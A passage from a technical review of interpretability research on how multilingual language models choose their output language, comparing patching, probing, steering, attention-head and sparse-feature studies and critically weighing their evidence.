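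All donors were English, so these experiments measure when an English state overrides another language. In Qian and Scherrer's results, English was among the earliest languages to take effect. The language of a Hindi or Chinese donor might take effect even later, in which case the relation would still come first.

### Word order before language

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) adds word order to the comparison. The experiments use short translations that are already partly written. A recipient prompt may ask for "I saw the green car" in French and end after *J'ai vu la*. French puts the noun first here, so the next word should be *voiture*. The donor asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch and ends after *Ik zag de*, where the next word is the adjective, *rode*. The next word after the patch shows what has transferred. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

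| Patched from layer | Most probable next word | What comes from the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | *voiture* (French, "car") | Nothing |
| 14 | *verte* (French, "green") | Word order |
| 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and content |

At layer 14, Llama predicts a French adjective where French needs a noun, following Dutch word order.

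The study tested Llama 3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and the small model mGPT on three constructions: adjectives and nouns, verbs and objects, and modal verbs. In eight of the nine combinations of model and construction, word order peaked before language and language before content. In the ninth, word order and language peaked at the same layer.

This count overstates the pattern. For mGPT, the patch raised the probability of a word with only the donor's word order by 0.00, 0.00 and 0.02, so the position of that peak means little. In the two larger models, the rises were between 0.05 and 0.10. The count also uses the layer where each effect is largest, not where it first appears. A patch near the last layer reproduces the donor's answer almost by construction, so content can peak very late even if it arrived much earlier. In Llama, content peaked at layer 25 in the averages for adjectives and nouns,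 although *rode* led from layer 19 onward in the French–Dutch example. On 27 natural sentences, Llama's word order and language again peaked together, and the rises were only 0.04 and 0.01.

Part of the word-order effect comes from single attention heads. In Llama 3, one head in layer 14 had far more influence on the donor's word order than the average head in that layer. Aya Expanse has a similar head in layer 15, while in mGPT the effect is spread over several heads and mixed with the choice of language.

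To check whether these heads respond to word order or to particular languages, the study replaced a head's output with its average for another target language. When a prompt asked for French, substituting the average for Vietnamese, which also puts the noun first, had little effect. Substituting the average for German moved the prediction towards an adjective but didn't make German words much more likely. The shift was small, as expected from changing a single head, and it was missing in both larger models when the prompt asked for German. The head's average outputs were also no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different ones. So the head influences word order across languages, but apparently not through one common vector for "noun first".

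In the same study, logit-lens readings showed that Llama 3's middle layers favored English words but already followed the word order of the target language. When the model translated "red apple" from German into French, these layers favored *apple*, the word French puts first. In the opposite direction, they favored *red*, which German puts first. A model can therefore have taken the target language into account even while its middle layers favor English words. In mGPT, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages, no English appeared in these layers.

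### Comparing the four orders

All four studies patch the last position of the prompt, so the position can't explain why their main results differ. The text before that position differs, though, because only the word-order study starts from a partly written translation.

| Study | Task | Models | Donor's language | Measure | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Translating a word | Llama-2-7B; less clear in three others | Italian | Most probable answer | Language, concept |
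| Fierro and colleagues | Completing a fact | XGLM, EuroLLM; not mT5 | English | Predicted answer | Relation, language, answer |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Continuing a translated sentence | Llama 3, Aya Expanse, mGPT | Several | Layer with the largest rise in probability | Word order, language, content |
| Qian and Scherrer | Translating a sentence | Gemma, Qwen, Llama 3.1 | English, German and others | Quality and language of the whole output | English, content, some other languages |

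The studies disagree mostly because they compare the language with different things. The concept of a lemon, the capital of Germany and the color of a car are all specific content, and the language appeared before each of them. The English stage in Qian and Scherrer's results also fits this pattern. A relation or a word order is more like a description of the kind of word that has to come next, and it can appear before the language does.

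The late stage for other languages is harder to reconcile with the rest. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same number of layers and nearly the same design. Yet the language effect for adjectives and nouns peaked at layer 16 in one, while Qian and Scherrer place the choice of a particular language at layer 24 in the other. Half of the donor languages behind the layer 16 result were Russian and Chinese, so it doesn't come from Latin-script languages alone, although an average could hide a later onset for these two.

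The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different things. The word-order study looked only at the next word and chose cases where that word identifies the language. Qian and Scherrer's figure for Llama requires the whole translation to change, and it comes from related languages, where the first word often doesn't identify the language. The late Khmer results in Gemma are harder to explain by a difference in method, but those recipient prompts were also unusual, because Gemma translates into Khmer poorly. None of the 22 pairs combines a donor in a non-Latin script with an unrelated recipient language that the model writes well. Patching a Russian state into a prompt that asks for German would show whether languages such as Russian take effect later than English, or only seemed to in the pairs that Qian and Scherrer had available.

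## Testing whether a decodable language direction controls the output

Patching replaces a whole state, so it can't show which part of the state carries the language. A linear probe can suggest a candidate. It distinguishes Chinese states from English ones by a weighted sum of their numbers, and those weights form a direction. Researchers can then push a state along this direction, or remove the direction from it, and see whether the reply changes language.

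### Linear probes

A linear probe gives each language $\lambda$ a score,

$$s_\lambda(h) = w_\lambda \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h) + b_\lambda,$$

where LN rescales the state $h$ to a standard size, $w_\lambda$ holds one weight for each number in the state, and $b_\lambda$ is a constant. The probe predicts the language with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights and constants, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

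*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* describes such probes for six models and five languages (English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese), with 5,000 training sentences per language. The probes read the state of each sentence's last token. Their accuracy is 99.8% across 268 layers. It rises by 76 points after the first layer, from roughly the level of guessing among five languages. A later version of the same work, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), gives the rise as 73.5 to 80.7 points, depending on the model.

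Accuracy varied more across models and languages than the headline result suggests. Averaged over the layers, it was 96.2% in Llama-3.1-8B but 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. For Chinese text, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 71.6% and fell to 59.2% at the last layer. If these averages include the raw token vectors, they understate the later layers by two or three points, which is too little to explain the 59.2%. The count of 268 layers is also puzzling, because models of this size have at most 32 layers each.

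The jump after the first layer depends partly on which token the probe reads. The last token of a sentence is often a full stop, whose raw vector is the same in English and Spanish. After one layer, attention has added information from the preceding words. The jump therefore shows that the probe can identify the language at that position after a single layer, but the raw vectors of the words themselves may already differ by language.

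Kim and Lee also tested whether a probe's direction points towards words of its language. They assigned each token in the output matrix to the language whose direction it most resembled. In models trained mainly on English, 69% of the tokens assigned to English at its strongest layer were English, but only 3.9% of those assigned to Chinese were Chinese. In models with more Chinese training data, the Chinese share was 16.4%. For Spanish, French and German, the share was below 2%, but the test seems to identify words in these languages by their accented letters, so it would miss most of them. This problem doesn't affect the Chinese figures. A direction can evidently identify a language without pointing towards its words, so pushing a state along it may change the reply only if later layers turn the push into words.

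### Strings that could be Portuguese or Spanish

Martins and Dunn, whose classifier identified the language at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, also studied sentences whose language is ambiguous. *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. They collected 70 such strings from news sources, had native speakers of both languages check them, and compared the model's states for these strings with its average states for Portuguese, Spanish and French parliamentary text.

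They conclude that the strings start out closer to Portuguese and drift towards Spanish from layer 4 on. Their table only partly supports this. About 85% of the strings were closest to the Portuguese average at layer 1, and 77% still were at layer 8. At layer 16 none were, but 68% were closest to French, a language they can't belong to. Even when a Portuguese sentence preceded the string, 97% were closest to French at that layer. Averages from parliamentary speeches may be a poor standard for judging short news sentences in the last layer.

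Changing the sentence before each string is a better test, because it compares the string with itself. Martins and Dunn put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each string and measured how far the string's own states moved. A Portuguese sentence moved them further than a Spanish one, which suggests that the strings were already closer to Spanish. The states of the same words therefore depend on the language around them, and the shift was larger in the middle layers than in the first and last.

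These experiments all concern text that the model reads, so they don't show whether Llama would continue an ambiguous string in Portuguese or Spanish.

Suppose a state contains two numbers, one for the language the model is reading and one for the language it will write. Ordinary Turkish text gives (1, 1) and English text gives (−1, −1), so a probe can reach 100% accuracy using either number alone. If the later layers use only the second number, changing the first has no effect on the reply. The two numbers differ only in prompts such as an English request for a Turkish answer, which gives (−1, 1), and the sentences used to train these probes include no such requests. So even a perfect probe at layer 1 can't show that the model has chosen its output language there.

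### Adding a direction and removing it

To find out whether a direction matters, researchers change the state along it. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1 that separates two languages at some layer, and $\mu$ the average state over both. The position of a state $h$ along this direction is

$$z(h) = (h - \mu) \cdot d.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the average distance along $d$ from one language to the other. Three interventions then test different claims:

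- steering adds a multiple of that distance, $h' = h + \alpha \Delta d$, to test whether the direction is enough to change the language;
- ablation removes the state's position along the direction, $h' = h - z(h)\,d$, to test whether the model needs it;
- a random control adds a push of the same size in a random direction $r$ of length 1, $h' = h + |\alpha \Delta|\, r$, to test whether any disturbance of that size would do.

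If English states average −3 along the direction and Chinese states average 3, then $\Delta$ is 6. Steering with a strength $\alpha$ of 1 moves a typical English state from −3 to 3, while $\alpha = 0.5$ moves it to 0, the midpoint between the languages. Ablation moves a typical Chinese state from 3 to 0.

*Steering the Language Axis* applies all three to Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16. The directions come from United Nations sentence pairs, 20,000 in English and Chinese and 20,000 in English and Spanish. At each layer, principal component analysis finds the 150 directions along which the states vary most, and the study keeps the one that best separates the two languages. The tests used 500 other pairs for Chinese and 100 for Spanish. Varying the layer, strength (from 0 to 30), prompt format and timing produced more than 1.26 million texts.

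These are results for Qwen. The Chinese figures are shares of characters, and the Spanish ones are probabilities from a language classifier.

| Switch | Strong result | Layers that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Chinese rises from 0% to 94.9% (layer 17, α = 3) | 17–23 |
| Chinese to English | Chinese falls from 89.0% to 0.3% (layer 18, α = 2) | Middle and later layers |
| English to Spanish | Spanish reaches 100% (layer 17, α = 3) | 5–7 and 17–21 |
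| Spanish to English | Spanish falls to 0% in several settings | 12–17 |

The random control makes it unlikely that these switches come from disturbance alone. At layer 18 with a strength of 5, steering towards Chinese produced 99.4% Chinese characters, while random pushes of the same size produced 2.7%. Steering away from Chinese left 0.1% Chinese characters, while random pushes left 86.6%, close to the 89.0% without intervention. The smaller Llama model was less robust, and random pushes in its late layers also partly changed the language.

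The percentages in the table are for settings chosen from a large search, so they show what steering can achieve rather than how often it works. They also don't measure whether the content stays the same, and the published examples show that steering can change it. Given a Chinese sentence about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize, Qwen correctly replied in Chinese that Dylan had won it. When steered to English at layer 18, it replied that he had never won. The study describes its steered texts as preserving meaning but includes no comparison with reference texts.

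Some switches were incomplete. Steering from Spanish to English at layer 14 produced a reply that began "La statement you provided", with a Spanish article before an English noun. Steering towards English at layer 12 left the start of a Chinese reply unchanged, and the reply switched to English only after Dylan's name.

### Does removing the direction stop the model from choosing?

In most layers, the decodable language direction doesn't control the output. When the study removed the English–Chinese direction from Qwen's early or middle layers, replies to Chinese prompts still had 89% Chinese characters. Only removal at the last layer, 24, had a large effect, reducing the share to 17.6%. In Llama, removal at the last layer, 16, reduced the share from 93.4% to 26%. The models could still write Spanish after the removal.

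Steering works in the middle layers, so the result of removing the direction there doesn't mean that the language is absent. *Steering the Language Axis* suggests that the models store the language along several directions, so removing one leaves the others. Later layers could also restore the missing information. After the last layer, only the output matrix remains, so no later layer can restore it. The large effect of removing the direction at that point shows that the matrix uses it to score Chinese and English words, but not that the model chooses the language at layer 24.

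The study interprets the switch to English as a default that appears when the Chinese signal is gone. Removing the Chinese signal without adding one for another language would also test Qian and Scherrer's English default. But the direction the study removes runs from English to Chinese, so removing it from a Chinese state also moves that state halfway towards English.

The steering results weaken the case for an English default. At layer 24, steering English prompts towards Chinese with a strength of 0.5 gave 98.1% Chinese characters. This steering should also move a typical state to about the midpoint. If the states during writing resemble those used to find the direction, states near the midpoint gave mostly English when moved there from the Chinese side and almost only Chinese when moved there from the English side. An English default would explain only the first result. Removing a Chinese–Spanish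 direction from a Chinese state would be a fairer test, because that change would not itself push the state towards English.

### Choosing where to steer

Trying every layer and strength is expensive, so several groups have looked for a rule. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes one for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. At each layer, each of 21 languages gets a vector, the average of its states minus the average of all other languages' states. The study then calculates how strongly each pair of vectors correlates. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{21}$ are the eigenvalues of the resulting table of correlations, the score

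$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

is the share of the variation that lies along a single direction. The study calls $f$ multilinguality and $1 - f$ separability, and recommends steering where both are about 0.5. In Llama this happens at layers 13–15, and in Gemma near layers 14 and 23.

The rule is based on the idea that a good layer needs both content shared between languages and a clear difference between them. But $f$ probably doesn't measure shared content. Each vector is a difference from the other languages, so the 21 vectors add up to zero with suitable positive weights and can't all point the same way. A high $f$ therefore means that the languages differ mostly along one direction, which might, for example, separate Latin from other scripts. The rule could still predict good layers, but for a different reason.

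To test whether a language direction controls the output, the study gave the models English sentences with a translation instruction in one language and steered the output towards another. It added the steering vector to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. These are the averages for Llama over 20 non-English languages, using an autoencoder trained on multilingual text. SpBLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and COMET estimates translation quality.

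| Layer | Outputs in the steered language | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.2% | 4.4 | 39.8 |
| 13 | 58.2% | 16.1 | 66.3 |
| 15 | 57.0% | 22.5 | 73.3 |
| 19 | 24.1% | 23.4 | 68.7 |
| 25 | 0.1% | 3.8 | 11.3 |

Layers 13 and 15 give the best combination, as predicted. But the table covers only five layers, so it can't show whether layer 11 or 17 would have done as well. The SpBLEU score at layer 19 is also suspiciously high for outputs that were mostly in another language, unless the scoring excluded them.

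The evidence for the rule is weaker in Gemma. Steering at the two recommended layers produced the requested language in 54.4% of translations at layer 14 but only 24.3% at layer 23. The choice of autoencoder also clearly affects which layers seem to work, although the study attributes the best depth to the model instead. At layer 6 of Gemma, steering produced the requested language in 0.02% of cases with the multilingual autoencoder and in 74.4% with an existing one from Google, but the translations were poor.

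*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes using the logit lens to choose which layer to steer. For each layer, Billa measured how often the lens's top word was the correct answer to prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". He then added the average difference in activations between prompts with a chosen answer and prompts with other answers, and measured how much more probable the chosen answer became. Across the layers of several models, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. Both tend to rise with depth, but in Gemma-2-2B a correlation of 0.51 remained after he controlled for depth.

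Billa's results show that being able to decode information at a layer doesn't mean that steering there will change the output. Trained probes identified the answer category with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe performed best raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best. Billa's explanation is that steering works if the output matrix would turn the added vector, taken alone, into the intended word.

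Billa didn't test output language, and his rule probably doesn't extend to it. In Llama-3.1, words of the target language rank highest only from a few layers before the end, so under the rule that would be the place to steer. But in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, steering at layer 25 of 32 almost never changed the language, while steering at layers 13–15 worked. A push toward a language doesn't have to resemble any particular word if later layers can use it to choose among words, as layer 8 does with the language mark in the invented model. Billa's experiment with refusals is a closer match for output language. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a direction for refusing requests had strong effects from layer 8 of 16 on, and refusal, like language, affects the whole reply rather than one word.

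### Too early, too late or too strong

Steering at an early layer tends to produce the right language but poor text. When steered at layer 6, Llama wrote in the target language about as often as when steered at layer 15, but its SpBLEU score was a fifth as high. Steering this early may interfere with how the model reads the prompt, since most of the content processing happens in later layers. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. Language accuracy was highest in the early-to-middle layers and translation quality rose later, so the product of the two peaked in the middle. Both fell in the very late layers.

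Late steering often leaves the language unchanged, probably because few layers remain to turn the change into words. *Multilingual Steering by Design* used the same strength at every layer, however, so stronger steering might have worked at layer 25. But when the study steered Llama towards the language the prompt already asked for, translation quality was better the later the steering was applied. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) steers only the last two layers of two small models, on the grounds that language differences are clearest there. Keeping a model in its current language may require less processing in the later layers than switching it to a new one.

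If the push is too strong, the text can become useless even though a language classifier still labels it as the right language. *LangFIR* found words in the right language that made no sense together, and in the refusal experiment Billa found repetition when the push was at least four times as strong as the one that had worked. In *Steering the Language Axis*, good settings at layers 17–23 of Qwen changed the state by about 10–40% of its length. The last layer was much more sensitive. A strength of 0.5 still gave fluent Chinese there, but stronger pushes made the model repeat itself.

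### Comparison with the patching results

Qian and Scherrer patched models from the same three families. The layers below are relative depths, and the models match exactly only for Llama.

| Family | Patch switches output to English | Patch switches between related languages | Best steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 (3.1-8B) | 0.75 (3.1-8B) | 0.41–0.47 (3.1-8B) |
| Qwen | 0.56 (3.5-9B) | 0.88 (3.5-9B) | 0.71–0.96, towards Chinese (3.5-2B) |
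| Gemma | 0.47 (3-4B) | 0.71 (3-4B) | 0.33 (2-9B) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering works best around the layers where the switch to English begins, even though the steering targets were 20 other languages, including Russian, Hindi and Chinese. This is evidence against a general rule that languages other than English can take effect only late in the network. It also supports the suspicion that the late onsets in the patching study were due in large part to its use of closely related languages and weak recipients.

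Qwen fits the late account better. Steering it towards English worked in the middle layers, while steering it towards Chinese needed later ones. But steering Llama-3.2-1B at layers 4–6 of 16 switched its output from English to Chinese, so Chinese doesn't need later layers in every model.

The two methods are unlikely to agree exactly because they change different things. Qian and Scherrer changed only one position, so attention could still retrieve the original language from the rest of the prompt after an early patch. Steering usually changes every position and continues as the model generates the reply, which leaves no untouched copy of the original language. Steering can therefore work several layers earlier than patching, as it did at layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B.

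The best layer to steer also depends on how many layers are steered. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), which uses steering to reduce language confusion, steers every layer of Qwen2.5 and reaches a line-level pass rate of 90.5%. Leaving out a single layer hurt performance most at layers 1 and 2, followed by layers 22–27. The middle layers mattered least, perhaps because the effect of steering earlier layers was still present in the residual stream.

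## Attention heads, neurons and features that carry the language signal

Patching and steering change the residual stream after a layer, but they don't show which parts of the model put the language there. Apart from the original token vectors, everything in the stream comes from attention heads and feed-forward neurons. A layer's attention contribution is a sum over its heads, and its feed-forward contribution is a sum over its neurons:

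$$a^{(\ell)} = \sum_j O_j z_j, \qquad m^{(\ell)} = \sum_i g_i v_i.$$

Here $z_j$ is what head $j$ has collected from the current and earlier positions, and the matrix $O_j$ turns it into a vector of the same length as the state. Neuron $i$ always adds the same vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation $g_i$, which depends only on the state at its own position. So only heads can bring information about the target language from earlier in the prompt to the position where the reply begins. Neurons can respond to that information once it is there, for example by raising the scores of Turkish words.

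### Heads that carry the target language

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, split sentence translation into two subtasks, writing in the target language and preserving the meaning, and looked for the attention heads responsible for each. Their prompts contained five translated examples, labeled only "Q:" and "A:", without instructions or language names. They then replaced the translations either with correct ones in other languages, to remove the target language, or with unrelated sentences in the right language, to remove the link in meaning.

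If a head carries the target language, its output from an intact prompt should partly repair a prompt of the first kind. The test runs the model on the spoiled prompt $\tilde{c}$, replaces one head's output with its average over intact prompts, $\bar{z}_j$, and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct next token $y$:

$$\Delta_j = \log p(y \mid \tilde{c},\, z_j \leftarrow \bar{z}_j) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{c}).$$

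A replacement that doubles the probability gives $\Delta_j = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. Because a translated sentence has many tokens, Lasnier and colleagues test at the position where the predictions from the intact and spoiled prompts differ most.

The study covered 11 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, translating between English and ten other languages in both directions. For each of the two subtasks, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same across languages. The two subtasks rely on mostly different heads, but they share more than chance would predict. The top 5% of heads for each subtask have a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads in either group) of 0.13, so about 23% of each group also belongs to the other, compared with 5% by chance.

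To test whether these heads are enough for translation, Lasnier and colleagues added the heads' average outputs to the residual stream while the model answered a prompt with no examples or instructions. With about 1% of the heads for each subtask, Gemma-3-12B translated about as well as when a prompt told it which languages to translate between. Adding the outputs of only one of the two groups worked much worse. Taking the meaning heads' outputs from a different pair of languages worked nearly as well, except with languages such as Wolof, which the model writes poorly.

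Lasnier and colleagues decoded the average output of the strongest language head in Gemma-3-4B. For French, it gave French words such as *pour*, but also "Quebec" and "France". For Swahili, it gave mostly English words for places and people, such as "Tanzania" and "Kenyan", which is hard to reconcile with their description of the tokens as mainly in the target language. The head seems to supply something closer to the idea of Swahili than to Swahili words, which later layers would still have to find.

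The positions of these heads fit the patching results well. In Llama-2-7B, Lasnier and colleagues confirmed four language heads that an earlier study had found important for translating English words into Chinese. They are in layers 12, 14, 16 and 30, counting from 0. The first three are in the range where Dumas and colleagues found that patching the same model changed the language but not the concept.

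In Gemma-3-4B, the two strongest language heads for English–French translation are in layers 17 and 24. Qian and Scherrer found that the same model switches to English at layer 16 and between related languages at layer 24. The head in layer 24 could explain the later switch. If it reads the target language from the recipient's prompt, it would reintroduce Nynorsk after an earlier patch had changed the state to Swedish, so only a patch after that head would last. Two heads and one translation direction are weak evidence, but disabling the layer-24 head while patching at layer 17 would test the idea.

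### What happens without these heads

Lasnier and colleagues also set the heads' outputs to zero while Gemma-3-12B followed an explicit instruction to translate. Without 1% of its language heads, the model could no longer translate from English into the requested language and mixed several languages within a sentence. Without translation heads, it often repeated the source text or translated badly. When translating into English, it kept writing in English whichever heads were removed, but the translations got worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did less damage.

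They conclude that English is a strong default, which the language heads have to override. The results only partly support this. The instruction was in English, which would favor English output even in a model without a default. And if the model defaulted to English without the language signal, it should have answered in English when translating from English, but it answered in a mixture. The other heads may still have supplied some information about the target language. *Steering the Language Axis*, which removed a direction instead of heads, reports a return to English, so the outcome seems to depend on what is removed.

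Removing a head is also easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a common shortcut that zeroes a slice of the attention block's output as if each head had its own slice. But $O_j$ spreads each head's contribution over the whole vector, so the shortcut removes part of every head's contribution without fully removing any. The correct method sets $z_j$ to zero before it is multiplied by $O_j$. The paper also recommends choosing heads on one set of examples, testing them on another, and comparing them with random heads from the same layers. The method can work under these checks, as it did in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, where removing the five chosen heads still had a much larger effect than removing the random ones.

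In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used these stricter controls on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text. They showed it colored shapes and asked "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese. They then replaced the outputs of 16 of its 1,152 heads with those from a run with a different image and a question in another language. The answer changed language in 95.3% of cases, but never changed to the shape in the other image. Replacing the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers had no effect.

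A different group of 32 heads reads the image. Replacing their outputs changed the shape in 82.0% of cases and never changed the language. Language and content separate more cleanly here than in sentence translation, perhaps because the answer is a single word and the content comes from the image. The language heads are in layers 19–35 of 36, so in this task much of the language signal reaches the answer in the second half of the network. When Gandikota and colleagues set the language heads to their average outputs for English in a test with ordinary photographs, 96.5% of the answers in other languages became English.

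How long an intervention must last seems to vary. Gurgurov and colleagues looked for heads that control the output's script. Replacing the outputs of the top five throughout a 60-token reply switched it from Latin letters to Devanagari for all 70 test prompts, but doing so only at the first token worked for 36%. In the opposite direction, the rates were 77% and 4%. By contrast, Qian and Scherrer changed the language of most translations by patching at the first token alone. They replaced the whole state, including the outputs of all earlier heads, whereas changing five heads leaves the rest of the signal intact. A script may also need more continuous control than a language, because a model can write Hindi words in either script.

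### Two meanings of "language head"

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, found most of the important heads in the lower layers. This seems to contradict the results above, but they used a different test, estimating for each language how much worse the model would predict Wikipedia text without a given head. Disabling the top 2% of heads for Chinese in Aya-23-8B raised its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, from 8.66 to 14.1, while disabling random heads raised it to 8.94.

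A head can be important for predicting Chinese text without helping to choose Chinese as the output language. For example, it might join the tokens that make up a Chinese word, which one would expect to happen in the lower layers. Liu and colleagues also found heads that matter for every language, about 1% of the total in Aya-23-8B. Without them, the model's average score for summaries in seven languages fell from 78.5 to 66.2, and it sometimes wrote nonsense.

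Still, the two kinds of head may overlap. Liu and colleagues report that suppressing the heads for English made models more likely to summarize a news article in the article's own language, without much loss of quality. Some of these heads may push the output towards English, or suppressing them may weaken the model's ability to write English and so make it less likely to use it.

### Language-specific neurons

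Research on neurons started from a similar idea. In 2024, Tang and colleagues measured how often each feed-forward neuron is active in text in different languages, and used entropy to find neurons that respond mainly to one. If $p_\lambda$ is language $\lambda$'s share of a neuron's activity across $n$ languages, one version of the measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_\lambda p_\lambda \log p_\lambda.$$

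With five languages, a neuron active only in Hindi scores 0, one equally active in Hindi and English scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. Tang and colleagues found the language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last layers.

Later work broadly confirms this distribution. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* calculates the same kind of score for learned features instead of neurons. As in Llama 3.2 1B, shared features are mainly in the middle layers of 12-layer models trained on different mixtures of languages, even mixtures without English. A model with only four layers does not show this pattern. Further training on Arabic, German or Chinese changed the features most in the late layers.

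However, patching can already switch the output language in the middle layers, where language-specific units are rarest. The invented ten-layer model from the first section shows how both can be true. Attention in layer 4 sets the language mark for both languages, so it would count as unspecific by its entropy score, although it controls the language of the reply. The neuron in layer 8 that raises the score of *su* is active only for Turkish, so it would count as language-specific. The language heads of Lasnier and colleagues resemble layer 4, because the same heads carry the signal for French in one prompt and for Swahili in another. Measuring activity by language tends to find the parts that work in one language and to miss those that control which language the model uses.

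The feed-forward blocks in the late layers probably do what layer 8 does. Gandikota and colleagues find that these blocks combine the concept from the image heads with the language from the language heads to produce a word. In *FFN Lens*, Li, Cao and Liu (2026) analyze the parameters of feed-forward blocks directly and describe three stages in building a prediction in the target language, which they call latent translation, semantic mapping and self-emphasis.

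Evidence that neurons control a model's output language has to show more than a higher probability for words in that language. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which tries to make Hindi or Spanish a model's default language by steering selected neurons, warns that an intervention can seem to work because it adds scattered Hindi tokens to the text or produces a mixture of Hindi and English.

### Late features that can be exchanged

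A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the feed-forward blocks with a larger set of learned features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the input to one block and can add to the output of that block and of every later one. In symbols, the features of layer $k$ are $f_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k h_k + b_k)$, where $h_k$ is the block's input and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The transcoder then approximates the output of a block $\ell$ as

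$$\hat{m}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k\to\ell}\, f_k + c_\ell,$$

where $D_{k\to\ell}$ holds the vectors that the features of layer $k$ add at layer $\ell$, and $b_k$ and $c_\ell$ are constants. This makes it possible to estimate how much an early feature contributes to a later one.

With this method, the transcoder study found a small group of late features for each language, some of them active on 50% to 100% of tokens in that language. They fail to activate mostly at the start of a text, where several languages are still possible. The study traced their activity back to features in the early layers and to the token vectors. Information about the language can therefore reach the late layers even though most features in between respond to all languages.

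The study then set the late features for one language to zero and added those for another, using their values from a translated prompt. For prompts such as a list of the seasons that ends "are the four", the word in the new language rose considerably in the model's ranking of next words. Making it the most probable word typically required changing other features too or searching for suitable values. So the late features influence the language of the next word but don't fully determine it.

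Because these prompts also continue in the language in which they began, a feature that recognizes French text would behave identically to one that promotes French output. The study found some early features that indicate the output language, for example after an opening quotation mark, but not consistently. The estimates of how features influence each other hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain what determines those patterns. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 178 million parameters.

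### A causal signal that sparse features fail to reproduce

Qian and Scherrer tried something similar in the middle layers, where English begins to transfer between prompts, but failed. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down the state rather than the feed-forward computation. Gemma's autoencoders have up to 262,000 features, of which about 100 to 150 are active for a given state.

They first asked how much of the switch to English these features can describe. Let $\delta$ be the average English donor state minus the average recipient state, and let the columns of $X$ be the directions of the 50 most relevant features. The share of $\delta$ that some combination of these features can reproduce is

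$$R^2 = 1 - \min_\beta \frac{\lVert \delta - X\beta \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}.$$

It was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 and 0.54 at layers 15 and 16, and recovered to 0.76 at layer 17. The dip coincides with the switch to English, although the values at layer 15 varied a lot between language pairs. The features still matter there, since 50 random directions in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional states would reproduce only about 2%.

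Next, they removed features associated with the recipient's language from the state, added features associated with English, or did both. They checked the features by hand and usually ended up with three to seven per layer. The share of English outputs stayed between 0% and 5%, the same as without intervention, whereas the whole-state patches and the mean difference produced 76% to 97%. Using up to 100 features or quadrupling the strength didn't help.

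The failure could mean that the English signal is spread over many features. It could also mean that the autoencoder misses the signal. Qian and Scherrer measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs a state $h$ as $\hat{h}$ by its fidelity,

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Suppose a state has a content component of 10 and a language component of 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as (10, 0). The error has length 1 and the state has length of about 10.05, so the fidelity is 1 − 1/10.05, or about 0.90, even though the language component is lost. Changing the autoencoder's features could not then show that the language component mattered.

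| Model | Fidelity | Error relative to the state's length | Result of changing sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.90–0.96 | 4–10% | No switch to English |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45–0.73 | 27–55% | No switch to English |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26–0.55 | 45–74% | Not tested, because fidelity was too low |

In Llama, the autoencoder loses around half of the state or more, and for the same reason the negative result for Qwen is weak evidence. Gemma's errors are much smaller but may still matter. In Qwen-3-32B, the states for English prompts and some of their translations differ by only about 14% of their length, as calculated earlier. An error of 4–10% could contain much of such a difference if it points the same way in most English states.

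The features can partly separate content from language. Qian and Scherrer removed the sentence-specific features from each English donor state. At layer 16, the reduced state still switched the output to English, and the output scored 4.6 chrF++ points higher against the English reference than with the full state. From layer 17, where content begins to transfer, the reduced state did worse than the full state, by 18.5 points at layer 28. But the reduced state keeps everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the English signal is in the remaining features or in the reconstruction error. One could test this by splitting $\delta$ into the part that the features reproduce and the part they don't, and patching in each separately.

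### Related languages and the limits of one position

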